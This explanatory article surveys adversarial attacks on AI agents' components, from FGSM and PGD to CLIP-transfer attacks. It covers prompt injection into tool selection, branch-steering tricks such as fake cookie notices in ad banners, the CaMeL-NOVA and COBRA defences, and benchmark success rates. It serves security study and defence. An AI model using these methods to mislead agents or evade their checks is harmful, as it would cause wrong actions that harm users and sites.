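# Adversarial examples against the learned components of AI agents: where they do damage and how robustness is measured

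## What is an adversarial example, and which parts of an agent can it reach?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the usual illustration, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognisers, text classifiers, video models and malware detectors.

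An AI agent is a system that takes in observations, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out, usually over several steps. It often chains several learned models. One may turn images into text, another may search documents, and another may pick the next click. A wrong label is only a nuisance in a program that sorts holiday photos, but it can lead an agent to make a mistaken purchase.

### Definition and origin

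Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input and y for the correct output. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The change δ is the perturbation, and the limit ε is the perturbation budget. The double bars denote a measure of size, which for images is often the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 16/256 then lets each value change by at most 16 levels out of 256. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong output t, so it needs f(x + δ) = t, which is generally harder.

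Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to compute such inputs in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that look for malware in PDF files and found them easy to evade. The other group, around Christian Szegedy, coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one of their pictures, a dog that the classifier AlexNet labels an ostrich.

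*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why a change too small to see can alter a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The change in the total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still shifts by only ε. With 150,000 inputs, about what a small colour photograph holds, an m of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5. Random noise of the same size moves the total much less because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In its example,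 an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

Models with different designs, trained on different data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attacker can therefore create an example using one model and use it against another, such as a model inside an agent. This is called a transfer attack.

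The budget for changing an input is a conventional stand-in for the requirement that a person would still give the right answer, and it works better for photographs than for most other inputs. Biggio and colleagues wanted the measure of distance to reflect the attacker's effort or cost instead. A spammer can change only so many words before the message no longer works as an advertisement, and someone hiding malware in a PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove it. The definition in NIST's glossary has no size limit. It covers any "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior", which includes stickers on a road sign and printed spectacle frames that mislead a face recogniser. A report that a model is robust "at ε = 8/255" is therefore evidence about small pixel changes, but gives little information about how the model handles stickers.

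### One lamp, five components

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to buy a brass reading lamp for under forty dollars on an online marketplace where dozens of sellers offer lamps. One of them is selling a plastic lamp, and he controls only its photo and description.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests web agents in a similar setting. The attacker is a legitimate user of the site, such as a seller or someone posting on a forum, who can alter his own content but not other people's listings, the design of the site, the buyer's request, or the agent's prompts and parameters. The paper therefore divides the agent's surroundings into a trusted part and an untrusted part, and draws the agent as a graph whose arrows show where each component's output goes. An outsider can reach a component if a path of arrows leads to it from the untrusted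 part.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues for analysing threats by the component they affect. Most surveys sort threats by type of attack, so they group a perturbed model input with a poisoned document in an agent's memory as "adversarial inputs", although the first calls for a defence in the model and the second for a defence in the memory system. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also divides an agent into components (perception, reasoning, memory and action), but objects to studies that stop there. It argues that the most dangerous threats often arise where components interact, as when a bad search result misleads the planner. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if one follows a single input through all the components it affects.

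The lamp photo goes to the image reader. In some agents this is a captioner, a model that writes a short text description of each picture. Others pass a screenshot of the whole page to a model that handles images and text together. The seller can alter only the pixels of his own photo, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues the altered image took up under 5% of the pixels on the page. A captioner makes the attack easier because it processes his photo separately, and later components then receive "brass reading lamp" as plain text with no trace of the picture.

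Attackers can also reach the component an agent uses for search. A dense retriever, one such component, turns queries and documents into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and returns the documents whose vectors lie nearest the query's. Since the seller writes his own description, he has some influence over its vector and therefore over which queries return his listing. If a collection accepts new entries from anyone, an attacker can also add documents designed to influence the results, which researchers call corpus poisoning. Agents with many tools may search for those in the same way, by comparing the task with each tool's description. The lamp seller has no influence over that index, but a developer who publishes a tool does. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents typically implement long-term memory as retrieval from stored text, so a note the agent saves about the plastic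 lamp today may come back in next month's search for a desk.

A router is a classifier that decides which model or tool handles an input. In the marketplace, it might send simple product pages to a cheap model and complicated ones to an expensive model, or hold back listings that resemble fraud. The seller can try to influence its decision if it receives the text or photo of each listing, but not if it receives only the buyer's request. The buyer would have no obvious way to notice if he did.

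The policy maps observations to actions, such as scrolling, opening a listing or adding an item to the cart. It receives both the listing and the outputs of the image reader and the retriever, so the seller can influence it directly through the listing or indirectly through those components. When the policy is a large language model, as it usually is in a web agent, the seller can also try prompt injection, which means planting text that the model follows as an instruction. In a robot, the policy may be a network that maps camera images directly to movements, and an outsider can influence it by altering the scene in front of the camera.

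The last group of components judges the agent's actions. An evaluator checks whether a finished attempt did what the user asked. If it didn't, the evaluator may write a comment on what went wrong, and the policy tries again. A value function scores several candidate actions earlier in the process so that the agent can take the best one. Adversarial inputs can reach both components, so neither is automatically a safeguard. For example, an evaluator that checks whether the agent bought the right lamp has to process the seller's photo of it. Wu and colleagues hijacked agents by separately attacking the captioner, the policy, the evaluator and the value function.

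### What the attacker wants, knows and can alter

The claim that an agent "resists adversarial examples" means little unless it specifies the attacker. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Biggio and colleagues defined one for their PDF attack as early as 2013. Vassilev and colleagues organise NIST's taxonomy along the same lines, and also by the kind of AI system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack takes place.

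The taxonomy groups attackers' goals under three headings from ordinary computer security. Availability attacks stop people from using a system, integrity attacks make it produce what the attacker wants, and privacy attacks extract information. For generative models the taxonomy adds misuse, where the attacker tries to get round the owner's limits on the model's output. The lamp seller is attempting an integrity attack, because the seller wants the agent to finish its job but buy the wrong lamp. Among such goals, Wu and colleagues distinguish illusioning, where the agent gets a fact about the item wrong, such as its colour or price, from goal misdirection, where it does something the user never asked for, such as adding an item to the cart or leaving a review.

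Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has its parameters and can calculate exactly how its output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may be able to send inputs and observe the results. NIST calls everything between the two gray-box, for instance an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Few attackers have the weights of a commercial model, but Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as a test against the worst case. For agents, these tests also have a more practical justification, because an attacker can have white-box access to one component of an agent and only black-box access to another. As Wu and colleagues note, captioners and similar input processors often run on the user's own device, and these are likely to be models whose weights anyone can download. The policy that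 receives the captions may be a closed commercial model, but an attacker who can control those captions does not need the policy's weights.

An attacker without such an opening can use transfer. Biggio and colleagues also modelled this case, in which a less informed attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier and attacks that. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

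Agents fit NIST's taxonomy least neatly in how it classifies an attacker's access. For predictive models such as classifiers, NIST lists "testing data control", the ability to perturb the inputs of a deployed model. For generative models, it lists "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. The seller's photo gives him both, because it is a perturbed test input for the captioner and a web resource controlled by a stranger for the agent as a whole. The research literature is divided in a similar way. Chu's survey of agent security covers 116 papers and expressly excludes classical attacks on vision models. The seller may also have what NIST calls query access, if he can run the same agent on his own listing and watch what it buys.

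All of this happens after training. NIST calls such attacks evasion when they change a deployed model's predictions, and it reserves poisoning for attacks during training, when someone plants bad data or tampers with the model's parameters. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so it gives correct answers again once the altered input is gone, while a poisoned model keeps its flaw. Backdoor attacks need both steps, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and shows it to the model later. The lamp seller doesn't interfere with training, so his attack is evasion. Corpus poisoning, despite its name, is also a run-time attack, because adding documents to a collection doesn't change the retriever's parameters. NIST classifies a similar attack, knowledge-base poisoning, as an attack on deployed generative systems.

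### Two numbers

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Benign utility, which Wu and colleagues call the benign success rate, is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.

Suppose the agent buys a suitable lamp in 80 of 100 undisturbed runs, and buys the plastic lamp in 30 of 100 runs with the altered photo. Benign utility is 80% and attack success is 30%. These rates don't show what happened in the other 70 attacked runs. The agent may have bought the brass lamp in all of them, or it may have gone off task and bought nothing. A buyer would consider buying nothing a harm, but it isn't included in a targeted attack success rate.

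A low attack success rate can also make a weak agent look robust. An agent that rarely manages to complete a purchase will rarely complete the one the seller wants, and Wu and colleagues found that task success and attack success tended to rise together across models and settings. They began each test on the page with the altered content, because an attack cannot succeed if the agent never comes across it. Their rates therefore describe what happens once the agent has reached the listing, and don't account for the chance that it never reaches a listing deep in the search results.

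## How does this differ from attacking the language model alone?

Two well-known attacks, jailbreaking and prompt injection, target the language model itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb. The jailbreaker is usually the person using the model, whereas the planted instructions in a prompt injection usually work against that person. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking.

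Both attacks are related to the altered lamp photo. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes jailbreaking as the form adversarial examples take in language models, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls jailbreaks and prompt injections instances of the "exact same" problems researchers had studied for a decade. But the attacks differ in ways that affect which defences can work.

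| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Attack on a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | The chance that the model complies with a forbidden request | The chance that the model carries out a planted instruction | The component's error, such as a false caption or a higher search rank |
| Must the input mean anything to a reader? | Usually, though computer-generated ones are often gibberish | Usually | No |
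| Which output goes wrong | The model's reply | The agent's next action | A caption, ranking, route or score that later components use |
| Where a repair would go | The model's training, and filters around it | Limits outside the model on what the agent can do | The component, or a check on its output |

An attack on a classifier tries to increase the model's error, which a computer can calculate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that jailbreaks have no such calculable goal, because nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Attackers use a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. They also have to search over words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Rando and colleagues judged these searches to be close to random and found that handwritten attacks were still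 the strongest. Prompt injection often has a clearer goal, since a tester can check, for example, whether the agent sent a particular email, but most of those attacks were handwritten too.

People can write jailbreaks because they often work through meaning, for instance by role-play or by persuasion over several turns. Anyone can crop or blur a picture, but hardly anyone could work out by hand which of 150,000 pixel values to raise and which to lower to fool a model.

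The perturbation budget has no natural counterpart in attacks on language models. It limits changes to an image because the caption "brass lamp" is an error only if the altered photo still shows a plastic lamp. Bomb instructions are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreaker can type anything at any length. Some researchers think this makes jailbreaks easier to defend against, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while a classifier must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, which makes it hard to define or test whether a model avoids harmful outputs altogether.

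The lack of a perturbation budget also limits the available defences. When perturbations are bounded, developers can train a model on the worst inputs they find within the budget, and for some models they can prove that no input within it changes the output. Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences for language models while nobody can define the attacker's goal or bound the inputs.

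David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection is hard to prevent because of how language models work. A database can keep commands apart from the data they act on, which is how programmers defeated SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles database commands into web forms. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing in that process marks a job applicant's CV as data and the recruiter's request as an instruction. He therefore recommends using ordinary, non-AI code to restrict what the system can do. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

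That rule would stop an agent from following instructions in a stranger's message to email passwords. It is much harder to apply to the lamp purchase, because the agent has to process pages written by sellers and then spend the buyer's money. Buying the plastic lamp requires the same privileges as buying the brass one.

### Where the boundary blurs

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two designs for computer-use agents, which work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Some agents divide the work among specialised modules, while others use a single vision-language model that takes in the screenshot, reasons about the task and outputs the next click. In the single-model design, the same network reads the image and chooses the action, so an attacker can optimise an advertisement's pixels directly to produce a chosen click, with no intermediate caption to inspect. The resulting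 image is an adversarial example, but it has the same effect as a planted instruction. An image can also contain a written instruction, which is a form of prompt injection.

An attack on tool search can deliberately target both the language model and another learned component, the retriever. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that pick a tool in two stages. A retriever finds the five tool descriptions closest to the task, and a language model chooses among them. The attacker publishes one tool with a two-part description. The first part is written to match likely tasks so that the retriever selects the tool, and the second is written to make the language model choose it.

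The retrieval text and the selection text were tested separately on one task, with GPT-4o as the language model. In the gradient-free version, the retrieval text alone got the tool onto the shortlist every time, but GPT-4o chose it only 5% of the time. With the selection text alone, the tool was shortlisted in 65% of trials and chosen in 63%, so GPT-4o nearly always chose it when it was on the shortlist. With both texts, GPT-4o chose the tool 99% of the time. A defence that looks only for instructions would miss the text that misleads the retriever. The selection text works only on a component that responds to persuasion, and a router can't carry out an order because it only outputs a choice of route.

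### A plan written before the page loads

A cleaner way to separate the two threats is to build an agent in which planted instructions cannot work and see what still goes wrong. Foerster and colleagues did this with CaMeL-NOVA, which builds on two earlier designs. In 2023, Willison proposed using one model to plan and another to handle untrusted material. Debenedetti and colleagues then applied this idea in CaMeL, a system for agents that work with text-based tools.

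The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and a list of available functions, but never a screenshot or any text from a web page. Before the agent opens anything, the planner writes a complete program for the task, with branches for the situations it expects. For the lamp, the program might accept a cookie notice if one is visible, use the marketplace's search box if the browser is already on the site, and otherwise open the site first.

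Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. When a step depends on what is on the screen, the software calls a separate vision model, which returns a description or the coordinates of a button. Another call compares the description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the result determines which branch runs. The program then clicks or types. The planner doesn't receive any of these results, and the vision model can't add lines to the program.

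Suppose a seller's page tells the agent to post a five-star review. In a standard agent, that text enters the same context as the buyer's request, and the model may follow the seller's instruction. In CaMeL-NOVA, the text may still influence the vision model, but a program for buying a lamp contains no step that posts a review. Foerster and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The planner fixes the control flow in advance, meaning which steps run, in what order and under what conditions.

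The drawback is that the planner has to anticipate almost everything. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for computer tasks averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, against 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a benchmark of text-based tool tasks. About half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that a given run never used. The abstract reports that the agent retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed on its own, the agent with the isolated planner completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt.

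### Branch steering

Even when a program's steps are fixed, an attacker can still alter the information they use. Data flow is the movement of values through the program, such as a price, a pair of coordinates or a yes-or-no answer about the screen. CaMeL-NOVA must get these values from the vision model, which must read them from pages that strangers can alter. If an attacker makes the vision model return a false value, the program may take a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation, or click on the wrong thing, even though the attacker has issued no instruction and added no step. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

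Researchers built one attack around cookie notices. Almost any plan for a browsing task includes a step to find and close such a notice, so the attacker knows roughly what the vision model will have to find. He buys an advertising banner and draws a fake cookie notice in it. When the program runs that step, the vision model returns the coordinates of the fake notice, and the click opens the attacker's website even though every step was in the plan. The planner can't tie the search to a particular page because it gets no information about which page is on the screen, so the same trick can work again on a later site.

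Foerster and colleagues then added checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, where an ordinary image banner sits inside a frame labelled "Advertisement". It flagged the attack in 6 of 10 runs. But some banners let advertisers supply their own code, and the fake notice can then replace that label. A fuller check with a second vision model flagged this version of the attack in 5 of 10 runs. The first check also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the fuller check on 3, nearly always because they mistook a real cookie notice for a fake.

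Foerster and colleagues' other attack targeted UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model that turns screenshots into clicks, and assumed full access to its parameters. The user wanted a natural-products database on a medical website. The researchers optimised the pixels of a banner at the top of the page over 2,000 rounds, which made the model return the coordinates of a link to a particular drug instead. The model also gave a plausible reason, that the drug counted as a natural product. A check for clicks on advertisements could not catch the attack because the click landed on a genuine link outside the banner. The attack also got past the second vision model.

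This is one worked example, with no success rate. It is also not a small perturbation in the sense of a budget ε, because the banner started as plain white and Foerster and colleagues report no limit on how much its pixels could change. The cookie notice is a legible forgery with no perturbation, and a person could probably spot it. Both attacks corrupt the information that a sound plan relies on.

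Control-flow integrity still limits the harm an attacker can do, because the agent cannot take an action that appears nowhere in its plan. An attacker can send the agent to a bad website or into a dead end by causing one false answer to a routine question. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, and must mislead at least two calls to the vision model in a consistent way while the user is logged in, for instance the call that finds the recipient field and the one that finds the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that both reads something and sends something.

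### How often it works

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to clinical doses. An attack succeeds if the environment records the harmful outcome specified for that task. The researchers could run 74 of the attack configurations on existing agents. Of these, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against a standard agent, in which one model repeatedly observes the screen and picks the next action, and 65 (87.8%) succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. With one run per configuration, a difference of two attacks is too small to count as an improvement.

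The result fits the theory, since most of these attacks were designed to stay within an authorised plan. In one of the larger groups, the attacker changes a value in a form but leaves the approved action and destination unchanged. This can work without the agent taking a wrong branch, so the headline rates describe data-flow attacks in general. The theory fits less well for a group of attacks that try to introduce actions from outside the plan. An isolated planner should prevent these by construction, yet 89% succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. The scoring may explain this, because a harmful outcome counts as a success even if the agent reaches it through steps already in the plan. On OS-Harm, a separate benchmark, CaMeL-NOVA stopped all 51 injection attacks that Zingrillo and colleagues tried.

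STEER-Bench provides little evidence about adversarial pixels. Zingrillo and colleagues sort its attacks into nine suites by the kind of protection each one tests. They don't describe any suite as a test of perturbed images, and they don't report how many attacks use small pixel changes or how many use fake buttons. The 87.8% is therefore evidence that false or misleading page content can defeat an isolated planner. A seller who used an imperceptibly altered photo might do better or worse.

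Both agents in the comparison also used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to process the screen, and attack success rates on small models can be misleading. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* notes that recent papers report success rates of 42% to 98% for prompt injection, mostly on retired or especially vulnerable models. Its own handwritten multi-step attacks failed in all 140 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A stronger vision model might also resist some of STEER-Bench's attacks. But a false delivery address contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't obviously help against it.

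### Limits fixed in advance for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues propose a defence called COBRA, which keeps the isolated planner and adds limits on what each branch may do. After the planner has written its program, but still before the agent processes any untrusted page, another call to the same model annotates every branch with the websites it may contact, the operations it may perform and the values it may send. Each branch's limits apply only while the program is in that branch.

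COBRA uses ordinary code to enforce limits on the agent's outgoing web requests and tool calls. It checks the request that follows a click rather than the click itself, because the same click can open a preview on one page and confirm a payment on another. If a branch allows a payment of $40 in a certain field, COBRA blocks a request with $80 in that field, whatever the vision model concluded about the screen.

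Some values have no trustworthy source. If a user asks COBRA to send an order to "the saved delivery address", and only an untrusted record contains that address, COBRA is supposed to ask the user for it before starting. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases. In a follow-up on 11 tasks, a simulated user answered the question. When the user supplied the missing value, COBRA finished 10 of the 11 tasks in the harmless condition. When the user told it to rely on the record, it finished none and stopped safely each time.

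COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full STEER-Bench, including those that the older agents could not run. With the protection relevant to each suite switched off, 174 succeeded, so most of the attacks could do harm. Zingrillo and colleagues report that COBRA retained 97% of benign utility, and it wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs. It also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks.

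The 0% is a strong result, but a language model still writes the limits. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA's limits with ones they had written by hand for 30 cases, 28 passed, one was too strict and one would have let an unauthorised operation through. COBRA also needs a user-approved description of a website's operations to tell them apart, and few sites publish one. On the WASP benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused an operation on a permitted site succeeded without such descriptions and failed with them.

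The 97% also comes from STEER-Bench's own tasks. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51% as a standard agent and 39% when it filled both roles in COBRA. But UI-TARS, a weak vision model, improved from 24% alone to 37% with GPT-5, a stronger model, as its planner. Much of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from planning without seeing the screen, which hurts a capable model more than a weak one.

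COBRA can only enforce limits on what appears in a request. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of a checkout that sends item numbers but no total, so COBRA has to take the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review could imitate it. The plastic lamp poses the same problem. The order goes to the right site, uses the right operation and may well have an acceptable price, but brass probably appears nowhere in the request. COBRA could ask the buyer to confirm the material before it starts, but then the buyer has to inspect the lamps, which was the agent's job. Otherwise the purchase depends on whether the image reader describes the photo correctly.

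## How are adversarial perturbations found?

For each pixel in a photo, either raising or lowering its value will push a model toward a wrong answer. A white-box attacker can calculate which change does this for every pixel at once, and most methods for finding adversarial perturbations build on that calculation.

### The fast gradient sign method

The method starts from a linear model, where the best-aimed change raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers the rest. Suppose such a model takes a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and labels the lamp "brass" if the weighted total is above zero. If every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001 and the budget is 8/255, the attacker can move the total by

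150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7.

If the classifier converts its total to a probability with the standard logistic function, a shift of 4.7 can raise its estimated probability that the lamp is brass from 9% to 91%.

If he raises or lowers each input at random instead, the typical shift in the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the noise typically moves the total by 388 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012. A classifier can therefore handle random camera noise but still fail when each input changes by the same amount in a deliberately chosen direction.

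A deep network has no single list of weights from input to output, but it has a gradient that can play the same role. Training minimises a loss L, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the network as linear around the photo x and applied the rule from the linear case:

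x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

θ is the model's parameters and y is the correct label. The sign function discards the size of each slope, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε. This is the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The method finds the exact worst perturbation for a linear classifier with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ε of 0.25. At the same ε, a deep network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits after such a large change because the images are almost purely black and white.

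### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method uses the slope at the original photo for the whole distance to the edge of the budget, although the slope of a deep network changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. It works as follows:

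1. Start from the original photo, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the range an image can store.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y))), where Π is the clipping. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. If the gradient later becomes negative, the value can decrease again. The fast gradient sign method is the same procedure with a single step of size ε.

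Projected gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found that the runs ended at many different perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but with almost the same final loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments don't rule out rare, higher peaks that gradients don't lead to. A defence can also make gradients uninformative without making the model safer, so testers need attacks designed for that defence.

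The loop works with any objective that has a gradient. Wu and colleagues used it to raise the probability that an open captioning model would output a sentence the attacker chose.

### Averaging over transformations

A perturbation tuned to one exact grid of pixels may stop working when a website shrinks the photo, or when a camera sees a printed copy from an angle. To prevent this, the attacker can include such changes in the optimisation. He looks for the δ within the budget that minimises

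E_T[L(f(T(x + δ)), t)],

where T is a random transformation, t is the output he wants, and E_T is the average over transformations. In each round, he draws several transformations, applies each to the current image, computes a gradient for each result and steps in the average direction. For a web photo, T might resize and compress the image. For a sticker, it might tilt the image, change the lighting and imitate the colour errors of a printer. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The cost grows with the number of transformations per round, and the attacker gives up any pattern that works in only one view.

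Vision transformers, the networks that read images in most current multimodal models, divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the picture by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from two heavily overlapping random crops are almost unrelated. An attack that uses one crop per step therefore keeps changing direction.

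Averaging the gradients of K crops keeps the part they share. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ² and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K. For ten uncorrelated crops, this bound is σ²/10. When Zhao and colleagues removed the averaging from their attack, its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 68% to 57%. JPEG compression of their images lowered the success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left it about the same on Claude 3.7.

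### Transfer attacks

Without the target model's parameters, an attacker can't compute its gradient. He can instead send the model many slightly different inputs and infer a useful direction from its confidence scores, or even from its final answers alone, but the model's owner may notice or limit these queries. A transfer attack computes the perturbation without querying the target. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on models he can download, called surrogates, and then uses the resulting perturbation on the target.

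The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. Training pulls the embedding of a picture toward that of its own caption, so an attacker can measure how well any picture fits any sentence. Wu and colleagues attacked four CLIP models at once by maximising

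Σᵢ [cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Iᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))].

Iᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th model, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The text z describes what the attacker wants the target to recognise in the image, and z⁻ describes what he wants it to stop recognising. The lamp seller might choose "a brass lamp" for z and "a plastic lamp" for z⁻. Because the sum covers several models, optimizing it tends to produce perturbations that work on all of them rather than ones that exploit a quirk of one.

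With all four encoders and both texts, 71% of the altered images made GPT-4V, a model from 2023, write a caption equivalent to the target text. The rate fell to 46% without the negative text, and to between 9% and 31% with a single encoder. Wu and colleagues also had more success when they optimised the image at a low resolution of 180 pixels. They suspect that a larger image gives the attack more room to overfit to the surrogates. The resolution at which GPT-4V received the image made little difference.

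*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, reports a similar benefit from combining surrogates. One surrogate gave a success rate of 13% or 16% against GPT-4o, and two together gave 41%, but adding more raised it only to 45%. In a preliminary test on separate image encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP model and 39% to 45% on two encoders outside the CLIP family. Transfer seems to depend partly on how closely the target's vision system resembles the surrogates.

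Many newer attacks pull the image's embedding toward that of a target picture, and some also use target text. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) uses both, with three CLIP models as surrogates, to attack agents' long-term memory. Earlier attacks compared only the encoders' final outputs. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that images and captions already correspond closely several layers earlier, and that some of these layers resemble the target models' layers more than the final one does. Their attack averages over the late layers, randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during optimisation, and penalises perturbations on which the surrogates disagree. With the same three CLIP models, it succeeded on GPT-5.4 77% of the time, compared with 29% for an earlier attack. Each image took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

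### Transfer to proprietary models

Most of these studies measure success the same way. The target model separately describes the altered image and the attacker's target picture. A language model then scores how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score passes a threshold. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced the earlier attack, M-Attack. Zhao and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026 and have since revised it to cover later models.

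| Models attacked | Generation | Score needed | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 | 2024 to early 2025 | 0.3 | Over 90% | *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* |
| GPT-5.4 | First half of 2026 | 0.5 | 77% | Nie and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 0.5 | 82% | Nie and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | First half of 2026 | 0.5 | 81% | Nie and colleagues |
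| GPT-6 Astra | Second half of 2026 | 0.3 | 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Second half of 2026 | 0.3 | 61% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Second half of 2026 | 0.3 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |

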